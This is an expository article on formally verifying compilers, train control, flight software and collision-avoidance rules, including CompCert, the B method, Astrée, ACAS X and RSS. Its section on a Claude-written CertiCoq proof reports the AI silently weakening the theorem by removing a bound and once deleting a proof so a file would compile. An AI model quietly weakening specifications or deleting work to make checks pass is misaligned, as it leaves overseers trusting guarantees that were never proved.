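### The Csmith experiment

Yang and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of what the proof achieved. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and spent three years using it to look for bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert. Each program prints a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

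This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. Compilers may legitimately differ on these, so Csmith has to generate programs that don't depend on any of them.

The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another major open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. CompCert was no exception, but its bugs were in different places:

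- Six miscompilations came from the unverified front end, which reads the C source and prepares it for the verified passes. In one case the program tested whether −1 was at most the result of a logical operation, which is always 0 or 1. The compiled code gave the wrong answer.
- Two bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. Its instructions have only 16 bits for a certain memory offset, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert generated offsets that were too large. The assembler, the program that turns the compiler's textual output into binary, rejected them.

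Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes. In response to the front-end bugs, Leroy's group extended the verified part of CompCert to include some of the conversion rules behind them. After about six CPU-years of testing, Yang's group could find no miscompilation in the early 2011 development version. The middle end performs most optimisations, and they had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert.

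The total bug counts are a poor measure of how much the proof helped. GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and optimise more aggressively, and the researchers put most of their effort into testing them. CompCert's simplicity could explain part of the difference, since only 4 GCC bugs appeared with optimisation switched off, but 19 LLVM bugs did, so simple translation doesn't guarantee correctness. The location of CompCert's own bugs is stronger evidence, because the verified and unverified code belong to the same project. The comparison is imperfect because the front end handles some of C's most awkward rules, but the verified part included register allocation and optimisations, which often had bugs in the other compilers.

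A compiler can also do well on random tests without a proof. In a separate run of a million programs, the newest version of LLVM miscompiled only about two, after its developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith had exposed. Csmith at that time did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so its results are little evidence of how a compiler handles them. CompCert's theorem applies to every program in its source language, including those that no test generator would produce.

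### Later bugs in CompCert

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs known by 2022 and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage of the compiler, where unverified code expands certain compound instructions and prints the result as text. For example, CompCert printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. A more serious bug affected the code that copies blocks of memory. On four processor families, it could produce an incorrect program that compiled and linked without errors.

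Other errors were in the specifications. CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) lists two mistakes in its processor models, one about how PowerPC interprets a register and one about how x86 compares floating-point numbers. The generated code was correct, but the developers had "proved [it] correct against the wrong specification". Monniaux and Boulmé describe a similar problem with compound instructions that use a register for temporary storage. Some specifications did not state that these instructions overwrite the register. CompCert happened not to keep anything important there, so the mistake apparently did no damage. But a developer could have added an optimisation that relied on the register's old contents, proved it correct, and obtained a compiler that generated wrong code.

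CompCert's memory model also assumes that a program's request for more memory always succeeds, whereas a real machine can run out. In theory, a verified optimisation could therefore remove the programmer's check for a failed request as unnecessary. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

They found no bug in the foundations of the proof system that affected CompCert, and they argue that researchers focus too much on those foundations and too little on dull work such as testing that every instruction prints correctly. The bugs support this view, and the fixes in CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, also concern mundane details such as how the front end converts the values in a switch statement.

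### Nuclear reactors and aircraft

Framatome, a French nuclear company, uses CompCert in TELEPERM XS, its platform for systems that shut down or control reactors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the process. Engineers draw the control logic as a diagram of standard blocks connected by signals, and a generator turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the generator, checks that the C contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram and runs the blocks in a valid order. CompCert compiles the C only after it passes this check.

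The generated C copies large numbers of signals, so it depends heavily on CompCert's memory-copying code, where Monniaux and Boulmé reported the bug on four processor families. In an experimental branch of CompCert, researchers replaced most of this unverified code with a verified pass that also merges neighbouring copies. On real reactor-control hardware, the functions that copy input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, although verification usually comes at the expense of speed. Framatome still has to add the pass to its production tools.

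Berard and Kreckel state that none of this will replace testing of the complete system. The proofs connect the diagram to the executable, so engineers who analyse the diagram can expect their conclusions to hold for the program that runs. The proofs don't establish that the diagram shuts the reactor down under the right conditions.

CompCert has also begun to receive formal credit in aviation. According to its website, in March 2026 its use counted towards the certification of critical avionics software, in a computer for the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft, which was a first for any compiler. AbsInt, which sells the commercial version, did the work with guidance from Airbus. This took a huge effort, according to the website, although the main proof had existed for well over a decade.

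### A compiler proof written by Claude

In February 2026 the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 proved that a new pass of another verified compiler, CertiCoq, is correct. CertiCoq translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. The pass gives a name to every intermediate result, so that $f(g(x))$ becomes "let $y = g(x)$, then compute $f(y)$". Zoe Paraskevopoulou had tried to prove the pass correct herself but set the work aside because it was too complex. Her paper, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), describes how she gave the task to Claude.

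Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude to finish her abandoned proof, but Claude made some progress and then got stuck. She then had it start again, using as a template a proof that she and a colleague had written for a closely related pass. Claude could read the whole project and run Rocq to check its work, and it sometimes worked for hours unsupervised. She chose which part to tackle next, explained a few difficult steps in ordinary language, and reviewed the results. She corrected two commands by hand near the end of one file but otherwise wrote no proofs.

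| | Human proof of the related pass | Claude's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,294 lines | 7,783 lines |
| Time | several months | about 96 hours, 62.6 of them active |
| Human input | wrote the whole proof | 114 prompts |

The times in the table aren't a fair comparison of human and machine, since the human team also had to invent the proof technique. Paraskevopoulou didn't record how many hours she spent supervising, and Claude's proof may be longer partly because it is more verbose. Still, Claude took only days to finish a proof that an expert had given up on. CompCert's three person-years also included designing the compiler and defining its languages, work that CertiCoq's developers had already done before Claude started.

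The most worrying incident concerned programs that run forever. To show that such a program still runs forever after compilation, the theorem included a bound relating the number of steps in the two versions. The standard argument fails for this pass because the compiled program can take fewer steps than the source. Claude removed the bound from the theorem without reporting the difficulty. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker theorem was true. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when she and Claude reached the final theorems. On another occasion, a file compiled because Claude had deleted the proof it was supposed to fix.

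When Paraskevopoulou asked about the missing bound, Claude explained the problem correctly and produced a counterexample, a program that takes three steps before compilation and two afterwards. The February theorem therefore covers only programs that finish. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that by April she had used AI models to extend the theorem to programs that run forever, and that she found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 considerably more effective for this than Claude Opus 4.6.

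## Driverless metro and airliner control software

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened as a driverless line in October 1998, more than a decade before the seL4 group finished its proof. Its engineers had proved that the software controlling train movements met its specification. In 2003, researchers proved that the flight-control software of an Airbus airliner was free of a class of errors that includes dividing by zero. Both cases bear on the common argument that years of service without a fault show that formal verification works.

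### The B method

RATP, which runs the Métro, turned to proofs after testing missed faults in its safety software. In the late 1980s it was introducing SACEM, a speed-protection system for a busy suburban line. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that the software passed validation but then behaved unsafely in trials on the track. A group of experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, used hand-written proofs to find and fix the faults. RATP later funded Atelier B, a tool for the method, and in 1995 it required its supplier to use B for Line 14.

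With B, engineers prove the program correct while writing it. They start with an abstract description of what each operation must achieve, then refine it in steps, much as seL4's layers refine one another. The last version is simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

In a simplified example, let $o$ be the position, in metres, of the rear of the train ahead, and let $m$ be the furthest point the following train may reach. The invariant is $m \le o$.

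1. The abstract operation sets $m$ to any value that is not greater than $o$, without saying how to choose it.
2. The refinement divides the track into 100-metre blocks and sets $m$ to the start of the block that contains $o$.
3. The implementation calculates this with ordinary integer arithmetic.

At each step Atelier B generates proof obligations, which are the statements that engineers must prove for the step to be correct. The second step produces this one:

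$$\forall o \ge 0:\quad 100 \left\lfloor \frac{o}{100} \right\rfloor \le o$$

If the rear of the train ahead is at 740 metres, the limit is 700 metres. If a programmer rounded up by mistake, the limit would be 800 metres, 60 metres past the rear of that train, and the proof obligation would be false and so could not be proved.

Other obligations concern the operation that updates $o$. If the train ahead rolls back from 740 to 690 metres while $m$ stays at 700, the invariant fails. The engineers can't complete the proof until they either make the software recalculate $m$ at the same moment or state the assumption that trains never roll backwards.

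### Line 14's proof and its record

Line 14's verified software located the trains, supervised their speed, decided how far each could go, applied the brakes and coordinated with the platform doors. It had over 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026). Atelier B proved more than 90% of these obligations automatically, and engineers proved the other 8.1%, or about 2,250, by hand. The manual share was 3.3% for a shuttle at Roissy airport and 17% for a later train controller described in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020).

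The developers trusted the proofs enough to skip unit testing, which checks individual routines, for the safety-critical components. They still tested how the components worked together and how the whole system behaved. According to Lecomte and colleagues, nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, either in those tests or in service. Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for safety analysis, wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification. Neither source is neutral, since RATP funded Atelier B, and Lecomte's employer, CLEARSY, distributes it.

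The original software's service record ended in early 2024. Rail Technology Magazine's *Construction work on Line 14* explains that a newer Siemens system has replaced it, and Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris* says the new system carried its first passengers on 26 February. Four months later, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) cited "over 25 years of reliability" and stated that the software "continues to guarantee" the line's safety, but those 25 years belong to the old system. Siemens still uses Atelier B for train control, but the new software needs its own proofs and has only a short record. It is also still changing, as Sortiraparis' *Why line 14 still has to undergo work even though the extension* (2026) reports that this year's closures will add features including backward movement, the kind of change that can invalidate an old assumption.

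The trusted base for a B proof includes Atelier B, which nobody has formally verified. Engineers can also add their own mathematical rules to help its prover, and a false rule could let it accept a false obligation. The later controller needed 3,000 added rules, which its developers also had to prove. CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1* describes how independent reviewers checked the added rules and reran the proofs when Siemens used B for Line 1. *BARReL* (2026) presents a library that turns Atelier B's obligations into Lean theorems, whose proofs Lean's much smaller checker can verify.

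### Track data and the whole railway

Railway software is usually generic, and engineers adapt it to a line by supplying data such as gradients and signal positions. Correct software can still act on wrong data. In the early 2000s, checking 100,000 data items against 1,000 rules took people more than six months. Lecomte and colleagues report that once engineers had written the rules in B's mathematical language, a computer could do the same check in minutes. French accident investigators have since recommended formal tools for checking the data of the European Train Control System. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) presents an industrial process for these checks and a plan to add language models to it.

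The specification is harder to check. A B proof shows that the software calculates the limit $m$ as specified, but a collision depends on where the trains actually are. ter Beek and colleagues describe this problem in a widely used Alstom controller, whose B proof could not guarantee that its algorithms kept the railway safe. Engineers then used Event-B, which extends B to whole systems, to relate the trains' actual positions to the zones that the software calculated around them.

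In 2016 Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered, but said this was "by far, not the case for the system level". System-level work has since progressed, and CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) announced that Atelier B had been certified for proofs about whole railway systems at the highest safety level. It listed applications in New York, in Paris and on the line from Marseille to Ventimiglia. Such a proof derives the system's safety from properties of its components, so somebody must still establish that each component has those properties.

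### Abstract interpretation and the Airbus proof

The program Astrée checks C code for run-time errors such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array and producing a number too large to store. Its developers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris based it on abstract interpretation, a method that replaces a variable's exact value with a simpler description covering every value it could have. The simplest description is an interval.

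Suppose a control loop starts with $x = 0$ and on every cycle reads an input $u$ between 0 and 10, then updates $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x}{2} + u$$

After one cycle $x$ lies in $[0, 10]$, after two in $[0, 15]$ and after three in $[0, 17.5]$. The upper end approaches 20 but never reaches it, so an analyser that went cycle by cycle would never finish. To avoid this, the analyser raises the upper end to the next number on a preset list, say 1, 10, 100, 1,000, a step called widening. When the upper end reaches 15, the analyser tries $[0, 100]$ and checks that it holds. If $x$ is at most 100, the next value is at most $100/2 + 10 = 60$, which is still inside the interval. By induction, $x$ never leaves $[0, 100]$.

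The interval is wider than necessary, which can cause false alarms. If the program also calculates $1/(50 - x)$, the analyser warns of a division by zero because 50 lies in $[0, 100]$, although $x$ never exceeds 20. Adding 25 to the list removes the alarm, since $[0, 25]$ passes the same check. The analyser can therefore raise false alarms, but if its assumptions hold, it reports every error that could occur.

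In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Nobody had to write a specification, because the rules of C already define most of these errors.

This is much weaker than a proof that the aircraft flies correctly. Software that moved a control surface the wrong way could pass the analysis if it had no run-time errors. Other researchers' proofs have included the physics of motion, but Astrée models the outside world with little more than a range for each input and a maximum number of cycles. If a faulty sensor delivers a value outside its range, the guarantee no longer applies.

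### Removing the false alarms

Intervals alone are too crude for real flight-control code. In an example from the École Normale Supérieure, a program records in $B$ whether $X$ is zero, then divides by $X$ only if $B$ is false. The division is safe, but an analyser that stores a separate range for each variable can't prove it. Astrée also tracks relationships between variables, including some specific to the digital filters that control software uses to smooth its signals.

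Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* how they chose which relationships to add. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm false and trace it to a weakness in the analyser. This process reduced the alarms on their main 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 for some versions.

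In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, then tested whether people who had not built the tool could complete the analysis. The program they analyzed had about 200,000 lines, and the first run produced 467 alarms.

- Many came from one routine that made Astrée's estimated ranges hundreds of times wider. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often. This left 327 alarms.
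- Others came from a routine that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. Astrée had merged all the positions in the table and could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers instructed it to analyse each position separately, which left 11.
- One of the 11 was a real error. The code checked that two hardware readings were large enough, then read them again and divided by their sum. By the second reading, both could have fallen to zero.

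They eventually reached zero alarms, but they warn that any change to the program may make the analysis too imprecise again, in which case the supplier has to adapt the tool.

AbsInt, which now sells Astrée, reports that Airbus has used it for several aircraft series, including the A380. Astrée checks only the source code. But according to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* (2026), proofs about the source can replace some tests of the compiled code on the ATR computer that uses CompCert.

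### Why these systems were suitable

Both methods benefited from software that was simple in structure, even when it was long. The Airbus programs repeat one endless loop that reads the inputs, calculates, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. They never request extra memory while running, and their functions never call themselves. Programs whose parts run at the same time and interrupt one another are much harder to analyse, and ANR's *INS* describes a separate research project to build a version of Astrée for such programs.

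Line 14's surroundings were also limited, since it is a closed track with platform doors and all its trains could carry compatible equipment. On New York's Canarsie Line, trains without the new equipment shared the track, which made the system more complex, although Siemens still developed its safety-critical software in B. The safety rule for trains is also narrow, and the software can apply the brakes when safety is uncertain. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent fallback, so safe behaviour is harder to specify.

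Finally, somebody was willing to pay for the verification. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or customer requires them, or when they make a process about ten times faster. Railway standards strongly encourage formal methods for the most critical software. European procurement law later prevented RATP from requiring B, so it asked bidders to use B or show that their own method could prove as much. Siemens found that the Canarsie software cost less overall than conventional development, but B has not spread far. ter Beek and colleagues report that its use for software outside railways has declined, partly because it requires experts.

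### What a clean record shows

Suppose Line 14's original software had no dangerous fault in its 25 years of service. If such faults occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda \approx 3/T$, or about 0.12 for $T = 25$. The record is therefore compatible with a dangerous fault about every eight years, which no metro operator would accept. Conditions also changed, as daily traffic on the line has grown from 100,000 passengers to more than 800,000, according to Mathieu Leroy (2025) in *Gérer un projet par les risques*.

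A clean record also does not show that the proof was responsible for it. The program that Astrée's developers started with had already run for ten years without a run-time error before they analysed it, so conservative engineering and testing had been enough. Mauborgne, one of the developers, writes in *ASTRÉE* that critical software usually follows restrictive rules and has "very few bugs (if any)". Airbus also had to meet a certification standard that relied mainly on reviews, analyses and tests, so the safety of its aircraft is weak evidence of what Astrée added.

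The errors that proofs exposed are better evidence. Since 2010 RATP has applied its own proof tools to train-control software that suppliers developed and validated by other means. Bonvoisin reports that each time, RATP found unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and engineers could fix them before the software entered service. These suppliers worked under the same railway standards, so conservative engineering can't explain the difference. The comparison would be stronger if RATP had published how many bugs it found and how serious they were.

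The tests run before Line 14 opened are more informative than its years of service. Testers were looking for faults in software that had skipped unit testing, and the developers report that the testers found none. This result may be partly due to the specification rather than the proof, since Bonvoisin observes that writing requirements formally exposes ambiguities in them.

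## Aircraft and cars: proving that vehicles will not collide

The Métro's B proofs and the Airbus analysis mostly concerned what software calculates. Whether two vehicles collide also depends on how they move, so a proof that they won't must include some physics. André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a logic for such proofs and a tool, KeYmaera X, that checks them. They used this approach to examine the advice that a new US collision avoidance system gives to airline pilots. Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proved a comparable rule for cars. In both cases the weak point is the assumption that pilots, drivers and sensors behave as modeled.

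### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. For example, a car's controller decides to brake at a particular instant, and the car then slows down smoothly. Platzer's logic states the safety of such a system in this form:

$$\text{init} \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then it is safe after every run of the controller and the physics, however many times they alternate. The star stands for the repetition, and the square brackets mean "after every run". The control part can leave choices open, and one proof then covers every controller that stays within them. The motion part is a set of differential equations that can run for any length of time, so the proof also covers the moments between decisions.

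Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at distance $d$ with speed $v$, and its brakes slow it at a rate $b$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the natural invariant is

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. While it brakes, the left side of the inequality shrinks at the rate $v$, and the right side shrinks at the rate $v \cdot b/b$, which is also $v$. So if the inequality holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops. The proof doesn't require calculating where the car is at any given time, which is useful because many equations of motion have no simple solution.

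A controller that runs only once every half second must start braking earlier. At 20 m/s, the car covers 10 metres before the controller can next brake, so the controller can let the car continue at that speed only if it is at least 50 metres from the wall.

### ACAS X and the region where its advice is safe

Large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) designed ACAS X to succeed it. ACAS X looks up its advice in an enormous table of scores, whereas TCAS relies on geometric rules. A computer optimised the table, mainly to make near-collisions unlikely and secondarily to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily.

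Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how a team that included Platzer analysed the table while the system was still in development. The FAA sponsored the work. The team's specification was that no other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. No system can guarantee this from every starting position, since two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. The team instead worked out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe, under the following assumptions:

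- The other aircraft, known as the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn, although its climb rate can change.
- The pilot starts to follow the advice within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, the limits are three seconds and a third of gravity.
- The system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.

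Take the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot can obey in many ways, but the lowest permitted path consists of a curve, while the aircraft accelerates, followed by a straight line. If the pilot reacts immediately, the height gained on this path after $t$ seconds is

$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches the target rate } v_c \\[4pt] v_c t - \dfrac{(v_c - v)^2}{2a} & \text{after that} \end{cases}$$

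where $a$ is the minimum acceleration and $v$ is the initial climb rate, both measured relative to the intruder. An obedient pilot is always on this path or above it. The instruction is therefore safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path:

$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \;\;\vee\;\; h - h_n(t) < -100$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance at the start, $r_v$ the closing speed and $h$ the intruder's initial height relative to the aircraft.

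For example, suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 1,000 feet per second. The pilot needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate and gains 39 feet in that time. The remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds. The instruction is safe only if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away when the pilot receives it. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 11,050 feet. The team's model of delay is more cautious because it also allows for a pilot who climbs or descends sharply before complying.

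Jeannin and colleagues proved that if the aircraft start in a safe region and the system gives only instructions that are safe at the time, no near-collision occurs, whichever permitted path the pilot chooses. Their proof uses the formula that considers every moment $t$. That formula is impractical to evaluate billions of times, so they derived a second version by hand, without $t$, and proved the two equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses these two versions as a case study in transferring a safety proof from one form of a model to another.

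### Checking the real table

The team compared the system's advice with the safe regions at each of the 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Each point is a combination of positions, speeds and previous advice. Unlike seL4's developers, the team did not prove that the real system meets the specification.

Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, they found 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no available advice was provably safe. The 2.3% figure is not the chance of receiving bad advice in flight, because the designers placed many of the points close together in dangerous configurations and real aircraft don't visit all the points equally often.

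A second comparison, which assumed that the pilot reacts immediately, found slightly more counterexamples. In one of them, the aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder was 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the pilot's aircraft was climbing at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have passed safely, because they would still have been more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally when they reached the same altitude after 12 seconds. But the table's advice was not to climb. A pilot who followed it would have levelled off after about six seconds, and the intruder would have descended to within 67 feet of the aircraft's altitude as the two met. The team traced the error largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates.

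Many counterexamples are less serious because ACAS X can change its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a second theorem about "safeable" advice, meaning that later advice can still prevent a near-collision. By this standard, the number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react.

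These are more worrying, because following the advice may put the aircraft where no later advice can prevent a collision. In one case both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher, 1,500 feet away and descending faster. The advice in the table was to maintain the descent. Even with the strongest follow-up instruction to descend, the aircraft would have descended too slowly to escape, but an immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

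Even a "safeable" counterexample does not necessarily lead to a collision. The team proved that its conditions are sufficient for safety, not that they are necessary, and some advice that fails the test is harmless. The ACAS X developers had independently found one of the published counterexamples through simulation. The proof's main advantage over simulation was that it reduced a question about infinitely many future paths to a quick calculation at each point, so the team could check the whole table in about eight days on a cluster of ten computers.

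The check was still only a very thorough test. An aircraft in flight is almost always between points in the table, so ACAS X interpolates between the scores of the neighbouring points. Jeannin and colleagues show that, in the middle of a cell, interpolation can select advice that is not the best choice at any of the cell's corners. The comparison also left out the adjustments the system makes during flight, such as those to avoid the ground. Later researchers compressed such tables into neural networks, which need their own verification methods.

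The most obviously unrealistic assumption is that intruders fly straight, and Platzer's group later relaxed it. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They prove that the first pilot has a winning strategy, a way to avoid a near-collision whatever the second pilot does within certain limits, rather than proving that one fixed path is safe. In some of their models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in one it can turn.

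The limits on the intruder can't be removed entirely. If the intruder is more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft, no strategy is certain to work, so the theorem needs a maximum for the intruder's acceleration. Both versions of the theorem also require the pilot to follow the advice, so they would not cover a pilot who obeys air traffic control instead. In 2002, two airliners equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

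### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

A proof about a hybrid system concerns a mathematical model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a deliberately silly example in which someone takes a verified model of a bouncing ball, renames the file "car" and reruns the proof. The proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer.

Platzer and Stefan Mitsch developed ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, to detect such mismatches while a machine is running. It takes a verified model and derives a formula that compares the state of the system before and after each step. If the formula is true, the model allows the step, so the safety proof applies to it. ModelPlex also proves that the formula is correct, so engineers don't have to trust their own translation of the model into a check.

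*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives an example for a simple car that must keep its position $p$ above zero and chooses a new velocity at least once every $T$ seconds:

$$p^+ = p \;\wedge\; p + T v^+ > 0 \;\wedge\; t^+ = 0$$

The plus signs mark values after the decision. The first condition requires that the decision doesn't move the car, the second that the car will still be above zero after $T$ seconds at the new velocity, and the third that the clock is reset. Suppose the car is at 10 metres and $T$ is half a second. The monitor accepts a velocity of −15 m/s, which would bring the car to 2.5 metres, but rejects −25 m/s, which would take it past zero.

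This check uses only the numbers, so the controller can be ordinary code or a neural network, even if nobody understands how it reached its decision. If the controller proposes an unsafe action, a simpler fallback such as braking can take over.

ModelPlex can also monitor the physics. In the wall example, the proof assumed that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s every second. If the car loses only 3 m/s in the first second, the monitor can raise an alarm that the theorem no longer applies. But if the car started braking at the last safe moment, the alarm may come too late to prevent a collision. A monitor for the controller can block a bad decision before it takes effect, while a monitor for the physics can only report that an assumption has already failed. Both also depend on accurate sensors, because they compare the model with measurements.

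Jeannin and colleagues proposed using the safe regions of ACAS X in a similar way. A monitor would check each instruction from the table and replace it if it was outside its safe region and a safe alternative existed. They discussed this with the system's developers, along with two ways to include the safe regions in the scores themselves.

### The safe-distance rule for cars

Roads are harder to model than airspace because there are many more vehicles, much closer together. Developers of self-driving cars often rely on statistics instead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider this a hopeless way to guarantee safety. They estimate that human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take on the order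 of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. Even then, a car that caused exactly one death per billion hours would have a 37% chance of completing the test without causing a death.

They also doubt that simulation can fill the gap. A simulator might accurately predict one driving program's accident rate but fail to show that a new version confuses human drivers by behaving oddly.

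Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye. It starts from the observation that no car can guarantee to avoid all accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The only way to rule this out is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. It formalises five common-sense rules:

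- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way when others don't give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The last rule can override traffic law. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of a car that veers into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears in front of it.

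The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then needs some time to respond, and after that it brakes only gently. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

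where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time and $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or more, and the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\text{front}}$.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response time, the rear car travels 15.4 metres and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. It needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 56.3 metres, so the rear car must stay about 83 metres behind it.

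The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 111 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 42 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 139 m |

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the proved gap of 83 metres is about 11 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the front car at 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The theorem would still be valid, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. A runtime monitor might detect the harder braking, and a rear car in good condition could then brake harder too. At 8 m/s², it would stop with about 50 metres to spare. If worn tyres limited it to 4 m/s², it would still crash.

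The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front uses induction over time. The car starts to drive only when the distance is safe. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at up to $a$ for $\rho$ seconds and must then brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or more. The safe distance is defined so that the car can't hit the one in front during this manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends when the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must wait for a safe distance before it moves off. The same argument therefore applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

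Under RSS, a car can consider each of its neighbours separately. Each neighbour imposes a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest one. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions carefully. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

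The original proof was written for human readers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X and proves that its rules for motion along the road are safe and optimal. It also translates the model into Python, preserving the safety proof, so that researchers can run it in a driving simulator. Monitors measure how well the simulated cars agree with the model, and a collision in the simulator can reveal a mistake in an unverified model.

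A car that never leaves the car park satisfies the safety rule, just as the sorting function that returns an empty list satisfies its specification. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognized this problem and made usefulness a separate goal of RSS, but the safety theorem doesn't prove that the car will be useful. Other researchers have since extended the approach to prove that a car also achieves a goal, such as pulling over safely.

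### What the car must know about its surroundings

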